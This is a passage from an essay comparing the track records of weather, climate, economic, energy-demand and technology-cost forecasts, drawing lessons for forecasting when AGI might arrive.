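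However, the adjustments might have been compensating for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim put the adjusted starting states into Pangu-Weather, the improvement was much smaller and peaked at 21% on day four. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they instead left the starting state alone and adjusted a small part of the model. This cut the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state. With so much freedom to fit a known outcome, either method might be overfitting, and Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that their 30-day result shows a longer limit. The same risk arises whenever someone tunes a model to past data, including a model of AI progress, because a close fit to the past may not help at all in predicting the future.

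### Why climate scientists can look further ahead

A harbour master can publish the times of next June's high tides, because the moon and sun control them, but can't predict individual waves. Climate projections are similar. They concern averages over many years, such as the Earth's mean surface temperature, which depend on influences from outside the weather. The most important is the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs from sunlight and the energy it radiates to space, and a day's rain in Paris has no lasting effect on that balance.

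Some averages are predictable at shorter range too. The ocean changes slowly, so during a strong El Niño, when the tropical Pacific is unusually warm, forecasters can predict something about the season ahead. Their forecasts are much less accurate without one, and ECMWF partly attributes its modest seasonal results for 2025 to the lack of a strong El Niño or La Niña, its cold counterpart. Snell (2026) reports in *AIFS-SUBS* that ECMWF has since begun experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

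A model that forecasts very well ten days ahead can be useless a year ahead. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI weather models out to two years. One model's values began to grow without bound after about eight days. Pangu-Weather stayed stable but stopped reproducing the seasons and settled into unchanging weather, while three others followed the seasons well. The researchers also gave two of the models the weather of 1 January but the date of 1 June, and both moved to June temperatures within days. In these models the date stands in for the sun's position, and it affected the long-run forecasts far more than the starting weather did.

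Carbon dioxide affects the climate in a way that physicists can calculate. It absorbs some of the heat that would otherwise escape to space, and the extra heating is approximately

5.35 × ln(C/C₀) watts per square metre

where C₀ is the original concentration and C the new one. Doubling the concentration therefore adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, whatever the weather was like at the start. The Earth then warms until it radiates enough extra heat to restore the balance.

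Climate scientists can't calculate the future value of C from physics alone, because it depends on how much coal, oil and gas people burn. They therefore estimate the warming for several emissions scenarios and make no claim about which will happen. In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a best estimate that the last two decades of this century will be 1.8 °C warmer than the late nineteenth century if emissions are low, and 4.4 °C warmer if they are very high. These are conditional forecasts. Estimating the unconditional probability of exceeding 3 °C would also require forecasting energy use, technology and policy for 75 years.

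*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) is the best test of past projections. It compares 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, and the number rose to 14 after correcting for errors in the assumed concentrations of greenhouse gases and other influences. James Hansen's 1988 projection was among those that improved, because he had modelled the physics considerably better than he had forecast human behaviour. It showed too much warming, largely because it assumed more methane and more CFCs (the gases that damage the ozone layer) than the world went on to emit. An international treaty had restricted CFCs.

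This is an impressive record for forecasts of several decades, though it rests on much less evidence than weather forecasters have. All 17 projections concern one planet and largely the same decades, so they amount to far fewer than 17 independent tests. A scientist who simply expected steady warming would have been right about the direction each time. Scientists also made slow progress on some important questions. In 1979 a committee chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The IPCC still gave the same range in 2013, and it did not narrow the likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C until 2021. The projections deserve trust mainly because they follow from physics that scientists have tested in many other ways.

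### Why economists miss recessions

Economists have had more practice at forecasting than climate scientists, because forecasters in dozens of countries predict next year's GDP every month and find out within a year or two how they did. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, examined such forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted 153 recessions, defined as years in which a country's output fell. In April of the year before, the average private forecast had predicted a fall in only five of these cases. Forecasters usually recognised that a recession year would be worse than normal, but they badly underestimated the fall until the year was almost over. Official forecasts did no better than private ones, and both also missed strong booms.

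Some missed recessions are to be expected. Recessions occurred in roughly one year in ten, so a forecast of "no recession" is correct about 90% of the time. Suppose an economist correctly sees a 30% chance that output will fall by 2% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 3%. Her average forecast is growth of 1.5%. If the recession comes, critics will say she missed it, although she had put the risk at three times its usual level. Publishing the probability of recession would have been much more informative than publishing the average alone. This does not excuse a forecaster who, in October, with most of the year over, still underestimates the fall in output.

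Economists lack the meteorologist's two main advantages. They have no equations for the behaviour of firms and households that are nearly as reliable as the laws of motion, and they don't know the starting state of the economy very well. American statisticians first reported that output fell at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008, and later revised this to more than 8%. Anyone who used the first figure to forecast 2009 greatly overestimated the health of the economy at the start. Economic forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, can also affect the outcome, because consumers and central banks may react to them.

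Decades of scored predictions have not solved these problems for economic forecasters. They have mostly learned how large their errors are, which lets them publish realistic ranges, but they still cannot see recessions coming. AGI forecasters hope to improve by scoring themselves on short-term questions about AI. They might likewise learn how uncertain they should be without getting much better at predicting the year AGI will arrive.

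### Growth over fifty or a hundred years

Economic output might seem easier to predict over the long run, because American GDP per person has grown by roughly 2% a year since about 1870, through two world wars and a depression that cut output by about a quarter. Perhaps booms and recessions are like weather, and the 2% trend is like climate.

If so, forecasters could predict long-run average growth fairly precisely. Suppose growth varies around 2% with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, and each year is independent of the others. The average over 50 years then has a standard deviation of 2.3/√50, or about 0.33 points, and a 90% interval runs from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year. But this assumes that the long-run average stays at 2%, which is uncertain. In *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, Müller and Watson (2016) developed a method for calculating intervals for average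 growth over 10 to 75 years that allows for slow, lasting shifts in the growth rate. A few decades of unusually fast or slow growth may then reflect such a shift and not just chance, so the intervals can be much wider.

Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, combined this kind of statistical analysis with a survey of experts. Their median forecast was that world output per person would grow 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. One standard deviation either side of the median gives a range of 1.0% to 3.2%, and the difference compounds over 90 years. At 1.0% the average person in 2100 would produce 2.4 times as much as in 2010, at 2.1% 6.5 times, and at 3.2% 17 times. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, there is about a one-in-three chance that growth will fall outside this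 range. The researchers noted that earlier forecasts had implied substantially less uncertainty. A richer world tends to use more energy, so climate scientists also face this uncertainty when they choose their scenarios.

### Steady growth or an explosion

Both of these studies assume that growth will stay within something like its modern range. David Roodman dropped that assumption in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy. He used estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. For most of that time the economy took many centuries to double, but in the twentieth century it doubled within decades.

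The core of his model is simple, although the full version adds random shocks. If Y is world output, its growth rate is

sY^B

where s and B are numbers to be estimated from the data. If B is zero, growth is a constant percentage, as in the American record. If B is greater than zero, a larger economy grows faster. There is a plausible mechanism behind this. A larger economy supports more people, who have more ideas, and these ideas make the economy larger still.

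If B = 0.5 and output is initially growing at 3% a year, the first doubling of output takes 19.5 years. By then the growth rate has risen by a factor of √2, so the second doubling takes 13.8 years and the third 9.8. Like the ever smaller gains from better weather observations, these intervals add up to a finite total, so output doubles infinitely often within about 67 years. When Roodman fitted his model to the historical estimates, B came out above zero and the median date for infinite output was 2047. By 2047, an economy that kept growing at 2% a year would be only about one and a half times its present size.

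Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than its recent steadiness suggests, and that we should take seriously the possibility of a great acceleration or a collapse. He did not expect infinite output, which is physically impossible. Many people who expect AGI soon find the mechanism persuasive. Extra output once supported more people, whose ideas raised output further, but since the nineteenth century richer societies have tended to have fewer children. If AI systems could do research, extra output could pay for more of them, and this feedback might return.

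There are good reasons to doubt Roodman's model. The early figures are mostly guesses, built from rough estimates of population and assumptions about how poor people were. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the evidence may fit equally well with a story in which growth was slow for thousands of years and then jumped once, with the Industrial Revolution. Recent data don't support the model either. World output grew by nearly 5% a year between 1950 and 1973 but has grown by little more than 3% a year on average since then, although the economy is now several times larger.

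A similar model has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had fitted two thousand years of world population estimates to an accelerating curve that reached infinity on that date. Population growth peaked within a decade of publication and has been slowing ever since. On 13 November 2026 there were about 8.3 billion people. The failure shows that a model can closely fit twenty centuries of data and still forecast badly. It does not refute Roodman's model, which is about output and allows for random shocks.

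Extrapolating from 150 years of American output gives steady growth, while extrapolating from 12,000 years of world output gives explosive growth. Which forecast is right depends on whether the last two centuries belong to the same process as everything before them, and on whether AI will change that process again. More data of the same kind wouldn't settle this. A meteorologist could check two conflicting models against the laws of physics or against the weather two weeks later, but an economist has only one history of the world to work with and may wait decades for the next test.

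### AGI beside the other three

None of the three fields has every advantage, so it is harder to dismiss AGI forecasts just for lacking one. Climate scientists have few independent tests and no control over emissions, but they understand the mechanism well enough to make good forecasts for a given level of emissions. Economic forecasters have good data and plenty of practice, and can at least estimate the size of their errors. An AGI forecaster has no agreed measure, no well-tested mechanism and no past arrivals of AGI to check forecasts against. The closest comparison is probably with forecasts of economic growth over a century, where careful researchers get very wide ranges even though they agree on what to measure.

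AGI forecasters could also make their forecasts conditional, as climate forecasters do, by giving separate dates for several levels of spending on AI. This would not supply the missing mechanism, but it would let reviewers separate mistakes about politics or money from mistakes about the technology, as Hausfather and colleagues did for climate forecasts.

| | Measured variable | Known mechanism | Number of scored forecasts | Sensitivity to human choices |
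|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Temperature, rain, wind and pressure at a stated place and time | Laws of physics, with approximations for small-scale processes | Many thousands a year | Very low within two weeks |
| Climate | Temperature averaged over many years | Physics of the Earth's energy balance; the amount of warming is less certain | 17 in the review by Hausfather and colleagues, all for one planet | High: depends on emissions |
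| Economic output | GDP, which statisticians later revise | Partial theories, but no reliable equations | Thousands for the next year or two; very few for fifty years or more | High: depends on policy, investment and invention |
| AGI | No agreed measure | Trends in compute, with no well-tested link to general ability | None for an actual arrival; some for short-term questions about AI | High: depends on spending, regulation and developers' decisions |

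## Energy demand and technology costs

Almost every expert who forecast in the 1970s how much energy America would use in 2000 expected far too much, even though energy seems easier to forecast than GDP. Statisticians can measure energy in fixed units, the records go back more than a century, and many of the power stations, cars and furnaces that people will use in ten years already exist.

### Forecasts of the year 2000

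*What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared long-range forecasts of American energy use with actual use. Many forecasters ended their forecasts in 2000 because it was a round number. The country used 103 exajoules (103 × 10¹⁸ joules) that year.

| Forecast | Energy use predicted for 2000 | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, a research institute, 1963 (medium projection) | 141 exajoules | 37% |
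| US government, shortly before the 1973 oil embargo | 201 exajoules | 95% |
| Revision by one of the government forecasters, 1975 | 172 exajoules | 67% |
| The economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson, 1979 | 168 exajoules | 63% |

The government forecasters assumed that energy use would keep growing at 3.6% a year, much as it had for the previous two decades, and that it would keep rising in step with GDP. Then Arab oil producers cut off supplies to the United States in 1973, and a second oil shock followed in 1979. Americans responded by using energy more efficiently, and energy use no longer kept pace with GDP.

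Forecasters could badly misjudge energy consumption even if they predicted prices correctly. Hudson and Jorgenson assumed an oil price of about $25 a barrel in 2000, which was close to the actual price, and still overestimated consumption by more than 60%. Later researchers found that models of this kind matched actual consumption only if they assumed energy prices several times higher than the real ones. They attributed this to the models' inability to represent how economic conditions lead people to develop better technology.

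A forecast could also be right by luck. The 1963 study predicted energy use in 1980 almost exactly, because it expected too little growth before the embargo and too much afterwards. Amory Lovins, a physicist who campaigned for energy efficiency, came very close to the total for 2000. But his scenario included no nuclear power and had energy use falling by then, when it was actually rising by 1.7% a year. He wanted to show that the country could choose a low-energy future rather than predict the most likely one.

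Asking experts which forecasts were well made would not have helped much. When almost 200 energy specialists graded 14 studies, those who favoured economic growth and nuclear power gave Lovins's analysis an E, the lowest mark, while those more worried about the environment gave it an A−. A complicated model was not necessarily better than a simple one either. A team at a research institute in Austria spent several years and millions of dollars modelling future energy supply. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar, reproduced the results almost exactly with a hand calculator and a few of the team's assumptions.

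Craig and colleagues explain these failures with a test that James Hodges and James Dewar proposed for models. People can have high confidence in a model's predictions only if they can observe the thing being modelled, its structure stays constant over time and when conditions outside the model change, and they can collect plenty of accurate data. Satellite orbits meet all these conditions. Energy use over several decades is observable and well recorded, but its structure keeps changing. AGI forecasters face the same problem, and they also lack an agreed way to observe general ability.

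The energy scholar Vaclav Smil concluded from this history that "we should abandon all detailed quantitative point forecasts," according to *Energy Futures*, a review of one of his books in Issues in Science and Technology. He still saw value in working out how to respond to a range of possible futures. That is good advice for a government setting policy for 2050, but a utility that has to order a power station needs some idea of how much electricity its customers will use.

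Forecasters can often justify their forecasts of energy demand over shorter periods. In the 1970s Californian officials noticed that nearly every home in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning, and correctly forecast that growth in demand for it would slow. The state's forecasts of peak demand from 1988 onwards were generally within 5% of the actual figure. California still had repeated blackouts in 2000 and 2001. A dry winter had reduced hydroelectric supplies from neighbouring states, many power plants had shut down at once, and some suppliers may have manipulated the market. Nearly everyone had failed to foresee that combination, although the demand forecasts were fairly good.

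### Errors by quantity and lead time

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes long-range energy projections and regularly compares old ones with the outcomes. Its *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) covers outlooks published since 1994. The table gives the average error over all lead times, then the spread (standard deviation) of the errors one, five and ten years after the first year of the projection. For prices, the spread is given as a multiple, so ×1.9 means that a typical error was a factor of 1.9 in either direction.

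| Quantity | Average error | Spread at 1 year | Spread at 5 years | Spread at 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy consumption | 9.2% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Coal consumption | 36.0% | 5.3% | 21% | 41% |
| Crude oil price, after inflation | 45.6% | ×1.2 | ×1.9 | ×2.2 |
| Natural gas price for power stations, after inflation | 46.9% | ×1.2 | ×1.7 | ×1.9 |

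EIA's projections of total consumption are relatively accurate because energy-using equipment is expensive and lasts a long time. If drivers replace a fifteenth of all cars each year, and new cars use 30% less fuel than the ones they replace, the fleet's fuel use falls by about 2% in the first year and 10% after five. A forecaster who completely misses the improvement in new cars will therefore make only a small error at first.

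Nothing comparable keeps oil prices from changing quickly. Drivers still have to get to work and oil companies can't open new fields quickly, so when supply falls slightly short, the price may have to rise a lot before people use less. Electricity prices are steadier, and EIA's average error for them was only 9.8%. The error was small partly by luck, because gas and renewable power turned out cheaper than EIA expected, which helped to offset rising costs elsewhere.

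The spread can make forecasts look more accurate than they are, because it measures how much the errors vary and ignores a constant bias. EIA's projections of solar generation had an average error of 46%, but their spread at ten years was only 6%, presumably because nearly all of them were too low by similar amounts. The spread for oil prices shrinks from ×2.2 at ten years to ×1.7 at fifteen, but only a small group of outlooks, from 2007 or earlier, were old enough to be tested at fifteen years. The smaller spread therefore doesn't show that oil prices become easier to predict further ahead.

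The average error of 9.2% for total consumption also needs a baseline for comparison. EIA's latest review, *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), shows that American energy use has been roughly flat since the mid-2000s, while EIA's outlooks repeatedly projected growth. A forecast of no change would probably have been more accurate than most of EIA's projections since then.

EIA has a partial excuse, because its main projections assume that laws will not change. As a result, new efficiency rules make its projections of energy use too high, and extensions of tax credits make its projections of wind and solar power too low. EIA warns readers not to regard the baseline in its 2026 outlook as the most likely case. Holding laws fixed makes the projections useful for studying the effects of a new law, but anyone who wants a forecast also has to estimate how likely the laws are to change.

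### Shale gas, coal and solar power

EIA's largest recent errors came from new technology. From about 2008, American drillers learned to extract gas, and later oil, from shale much more cheaply by drilling sideways and fracturing the rock. In some years, gas production exceeded even the EIA projections that assumed plentiful supplies and faster technical progress. Cheap gas then displaced coal in power stations, and 98% of EIA's projections of coal-fired generation since 2007 were too high. Every main projection from 1998 to 2018 showed the United States as a net importer of petroleum in 2020, but the country became a net exporter in late 2019.

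The shale boom also raised the average errors EIA reports for its own projections. In EIA's *AEO Retrospective Review*, which tested projections up to 2011, the average error was 6.2% for crude oil production and 9.9% for net petroleum imports. By the 2022 edition, these averages had risen to 19.4% and 487.5%. The second figure is so large partly because actual net imports fell close to zero, which inflates percentage errors. In 2011, a range around EIA's new projections based on its past errors would have been much too narrow.

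Solar power is the best-known case. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich governments on energy, projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016 and had over 1,800 gigawatts by the end of 2024. Through much of the 2010s, the agency's main scenario showed yearly installations levelling off at about their current rate. When installations grew instead, the next edition showed them levelling off at the new, higher rate.

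The IEA's main scenario, like the EIA's, left out policies that governments had yet to adopt, but that explains only part of the error. Many modellers also underestimated how cheap solar power would become. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast its cost would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none was as high as 6%, but the cost actually fell by about 15% a year. More recent projections have often repeated the mistake for solar panels and batteries, according to *Clean technology cost projections*.

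### The experience curve

Solar costs had been falling for decades, so a forecaster could have done much better by simply extending the trend. One way to do this is with an experience curve, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after noticing that planes became cheaper as factories built more of them. The formula is

cost = a × x^(−b)

where x is the number of units ever produced and a and b come from the data. Each time x doubles, the cost falls by the same percentage. If b is 0.32, the fall is about 20% per doubling, so ten doublings reduce the cost to about 11% of its original level.

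An experience curve relates cost to cumulative production, so a forecaster who wants a date must also predict how fast production will grow. If cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 10.6% a year. This steady yearly decline resembles Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. When production grows at a steady rate, an experience curve and a constant yearly decline fit the data equally well, so it is hard to tell whether experience causes the fall in cost. Lower costs also increase production, because cheaper products sell better.

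Whether experience or time drives the decline in costs matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise production. If experience does, buying more solar panels now will make later panels cheaper. If the decline depends on time alone, the government might as well wait. The distinction has mattered less for forecasting. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested experience curves and time-based forecasts on past technologies and found experience curves only slightly more accurate. When one method gave a large error, the other usually gave a similar error in the same direction.

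Forecasters also have to decide which manufacturers' experience to count when projecting costs. Manufacturers of one type of electrolyser, a machine that splits water to produce hydrogen, may or may not learn from those making another type or those in other countries. *The structure of technological learning* shows that different reasonable assumptions about this lead to substantially different cost projections, even with the same percentage fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production.

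### Technology cost as a random walk

A trend gives only a central forecast, and an investor also needs to know how far wrong it might be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found a way to estimate this from the record of other technologies. They worked with the logarithm of the cost, y, so that equal percentage changes count equally, and assumed that

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + noise

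Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, and the noise is a random shock with standard deviation σ. This is called a random walk with drift. Unlike a straight line fitted to past data, it treats a shock as permanent. If a shortage of silicon raises the price of solar panels by 20%, a forecaster using the straight line expects the price to return to the old line, while one using Farmer and Lafond's model expects future declines to start from the higher price.

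With m years of data, the variance of the error in y at a lead time of τ years is roughly

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the brackets comes from the shocks that accumulate over the τ years. The second comes from estimating μ from only m noisy years, and any error in this yearly rate is multiplied by τ. The two terms are equal when τ equals m, so when forecasters look further ahead than their data go back, error in the estimated trend adds more uncertainty than future shocks do.

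Suppose a technology has been getting cheaper with μ = −0.10 and σ = 0.15, and there are 20 years of data. The median forecast for ten years ahead is e^(−1), or 37% of today's cost. The error variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 100/20), or 0.3375, so the standard deviation is 0.58. Dividing and multiplying the median by e^(1.96 × 0.58) gives a 95% range of about 12% to 115% of today's cost. Despite the downward trend, there is about a 4% chance that the technology will be more expensive in ten years than it is now.

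The same model can forecast when the cost will reach a given level. In this example, the chance that the cost is at or below 37% of today's level is about 9% after five years, 50% after ten and 85% after twenty. Even with a defined threshold, a well-measured quantity and 20 years of data, the forecaster cannot give a fifteen-year range for the date with 80% confidence. This is a reason to be suspicious of narrow ranges for AGI, where the threshold and the measure are both in dispute.

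Farmer and Lafond tested their method by making forecasts from many past dates, using only the preceding few years of costs, and comparing them with what followed. They used 53 technologies, most of them industrial chemicals, but also transistors, solar panels, televisions and Japanese beer. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

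Farmer and Lafond attributed the extra error to shocks that tend to continue, so that an unusually good year is often followed by another. Adding a term for this made the predicted errors match the real ones well. In the worked example, the term widens the 95% range to about 8% to 169% of today's cost and raises the chance that the cost will be higher than today's to about 10%. Even the corrected forecasts were slightly too optimistic at the longest lead times, though there was much less data there.

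One weakness of the test is that it excluded 13 of the original 66 technologies because they had not clearly become cheaper. These included nuclear power, whose cost had risen. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known to exclude it. The results therefore show how well trends continue among technologies that did improve, but are less informative about whether a new technology will improve at all. Expert forecasts of nuclear power costs were also poor, and for several decades their estimates for American plants were too low by a factor of about three.

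Solar panel prices after publication provided a real test of Farmer and Lafond's method. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. For 2024, the method gave a median of about $0.27 per watt in 2013 dollars and a 95% range of roughly $0.06 to $1.28. Chinese manufacturers were selling panels that year for around $0.10 per watt, or $0.07 to $0.08 in 2013 dollars, which was far below the median but within the range. This is a good result for such a simple method, although a range that wide was likely to include the actual price.

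### Comparing cost models with experts

Meng and colleagues compared cost models with expert judgement in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021). They took probability ranges that experts had given in earlier years for the costs of six energy technologies, used statistical models to make forecasts from the same dates, and checked both against 2019 costs. The models' ranges contained the actual cost more often, and their medians were closer to it. But nearly all the forecasts of both kinds underestimated progress. The researchers suspected that climate policies and market changes had sped up progress across the whole energy sector, which would have made many forecasts wrong in the same direction.

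Way and colleagues applied models of this kind to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, after testing them on more than 50 past technologies. They concluded that replacing fossil fuels quickly would probably save many trillions of dollars, even without counting the damage from climate change. Their cost forecasts depend on how much of each technology the world builds. The estimate of total savings is less well tested than the cost curves, because no country has yet run a large economy on the energy system they describe.

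Experts may be more useful when researchers ask them easier questions. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024 for technologies too new to have a cost record. They asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much each had to be customised for its site, then used the cost history of older technologies with similar ratings to estimate how fast costs would fall. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83 to 100% of the projected cost range overlapped with actual costs. AI researchers might likewise be better at judging the difficulty of a particular technical problem than the date of AGI. But turning those judgements into a forecast would still require a set of comparable past problems with known completion dates.

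All these methods need a series of measurements in a constant unit, and many other technologies on which to test how far the series can be extended. Even ordinary products are hard to measure in a constant unit. A television today costs less than one from 1960 and is also far better, so the price alone understates the progress. General ability has no constant unit. A forecaster could apply the random-walk formula to the cost of computing, which has been measured for decades, but would then have to know how much computing AGI needs. Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies don't help estimate that, because none of them had to reach an unknown level before it counted as having arrived.

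### Electricity for data centres

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills made a famous mistake about computers and electricity. They claimed in *Forbes* that the internet was using about 8% of American electricity, and that half of the grid would be powering the digital economy within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and others at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the calculations and found that all the country's office and network equipment, including computers that had nothing to do with the internet, used only about 2% of its electricity. Koomey and his colleagues later examined how analysts and journalists had unwittingly spread inaccurate energy figures, according to Berkeley Lab's *What Can History Teach Us About Energy Forecasts?* (2002).

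The internet grew enormously, so Huber and Mills were right about the demand for computing. But they greatly overestimated how much electricity computing already used, and equipment then became much more efficient. Between 2010 and 2018, computing in the world's data centres rose more than sixfold, while their electricity use rose by only about 6%. Companies had moved their work from small server rooms to large, more efficient data centres, and had made better use of each machine.

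Not every forecast of soaring demand is wrong. Data centres used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, more than twice their share in 2018, largely because of chips for AI. OK Energy Today's *EIA—Data Centers fuel strongest 4-year growth in US electricity demand* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the EIA was forecasting unusually strong growth in American electricity demand and named data centres as the cause. By then, many companies had already made the easiest efficiency gains, and AI developers were buying chips faster than engineers could cut the power needed for each calculation.

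Forecasts of how much electricity data centres will use vary widely. In 2024 the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, expected them to use between 4.6% and 9.1% of American electricity by 2030. Later that year Berkeley Lab researchers gave a range of 6.7% to 12% for 2028. In April 2025 the IEA projected that data centres worldwide would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than double the 2024 figure. Its scenarios for 2035 ranged from about 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours, depending mainly on how quickly people adopt AI, how efficient it becomes and whether developers can get enough power.

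Electricity forecasters can't avoid these questions about AI. If AI systems become able to do most office work by 2030, companies may want far more data centres than they are planning now. If progress stalls, utilities may be left with unneeded power stations, as they were after the nuclear orders of the 1960s and 1970s. Many AGI forecasters, in turn, assume that developers will find enough electricity to keep increasing the computing power they use. If a utility plans for rapid growth because AI companies expect it, and an AI forecaster assumes rapid growth because utilities are planning for it, the two may agree without either having independent evidence.

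## How past long-range technology forecasts turned out

Forecasters of energy use and solar costs extend a series of past numbers. AGI forecasters are mostly predicting the first appearance of something new, so the record of people who predicted inventions should be a closer guide to how accurate AGI forecasts will be. Luke Muehlhauser examined that record for Open Philanthropy in 2019, focusing on forecasts made at least ten years ahead. His main finding was that it is difficult to learn much from them.

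### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Many old forecasts are too vague to be right or wrong. One from 1964 was that automation would progress to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A grader would have to decide whether a chess program counts, or a program that only does well on IQ tests. Another from the same year was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate they had to be. By contrast, anyone can grade the 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, since the actual level that year was about 370.

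Even a precise forecast may be hard to check. In 1967, a forecaster expected the US to have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. A researcher who tried to check this found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people from age 15. In a larger project for the US Department of Defense, analysts extracted 2,279 technology forecasts from 300 documents. They considered 2,092 specific enough to assess but verified only 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

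Most old forecasts also came without probabilities or a baseline for judging their accuracy. Forecasters wrote "possibly" or "likely", which different people use for very different degrees of confidence. Random guessing provides a baseline when a question has three possible answers, because it will be right about a third of the time, but nobody can say how often a random guesser would correctly predict laser weapons on aircraft by 2020.

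Most of these forecasters also had little reason to try hard to be accurate. Muehlhauser found no sign that the people who ran or paid for even the best-known exercises had ever checked the results, and forecasters usually didn't compete on the same questions. Some may have had other aims. The US National Academies argue in a report that a technology forecast can succeed without being accurate. A forecast that gets an army to prepare for a new weapon might be useful even if the weapon never appears, but we can learn little from it about how well people can forecast when they aim for accuracy.

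Muehlhauser also doubted that researchers could tell why some forecasts did better than others, or whether the results would apply to his employer's forecasts. Hardly anyone has tested long-range forecasting properly, so people who call its record terrible have no better evidence than people who call it good.

### Studies that kept score

A few researchers have graded large sets of technology forecasts. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. A panel of technologists and futurists graded the list for Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) and judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. If "very likely" means something like 90%, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. They did much better on computers and communications,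 where about 80% of their forecasts were correct. Albright suggested that this was because computing was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, so they had a trend to extend.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a more favourable verdict. Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts about the military technology of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts, at least four per forecast. They counted a forecast as entirely true if, anywhere in the world, a complete system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. They could also give partial credit. The average grade was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about sensing, communications and other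 information technology averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

That is a high score for forecasts of twenty years or more, but it is hard to interpret because Kott and Perconti had no baseline, and some of the forecasts may have looked safe in the 1990s. They also turned hedged statements, such as that a system might be available if research went well, into plain assertions that it would be. This may have been unfair to cautious forecasters, and it makes calibration impossible to check. The list also includes forecasts that contradict each other. One was that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aircraft, and another was that no aircraft or ground vehicle would have one.

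Kott and Perconti compare their result with an even smaller test over a similar period. In 1981 researchers made 18 predictions about mental health care, nine that something would happen and nine that it would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 (72%) had proved correct, but someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about one time in twenty.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) got far lower figures because they graded the timing. Their study belongs to the same Department of Defense project, which had verified 310 forecasts before it was extended. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the lead time from the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for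 eleven years or more. The 14% doesn't cover forecasts of more than twenty years, which they had excluded as outliers.

The gap between 76% and 14% comes partly from different scoring rules. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that armies would have armed drones by 2020. The United States first used them in combat in 2001. Kott and Perconti would count this forecast as entirely true, because the drones existed by 2020. Under the 30% rule, the drones would have had to appear between mid-2012 and mid-2027, so the forecast would fail because they appeared too early. Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up study but criticised it for treating every forecast as a claim about timing, which produced odd verdicts.

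The choice of rule also matters for AGI. A government that wants to be ready by 2040 may not care whether AGI arrives in 2031 or 2038. But a forecaster who publishes a median of 2033 is predicting timing, and past forecasts have a much worse record on timing.

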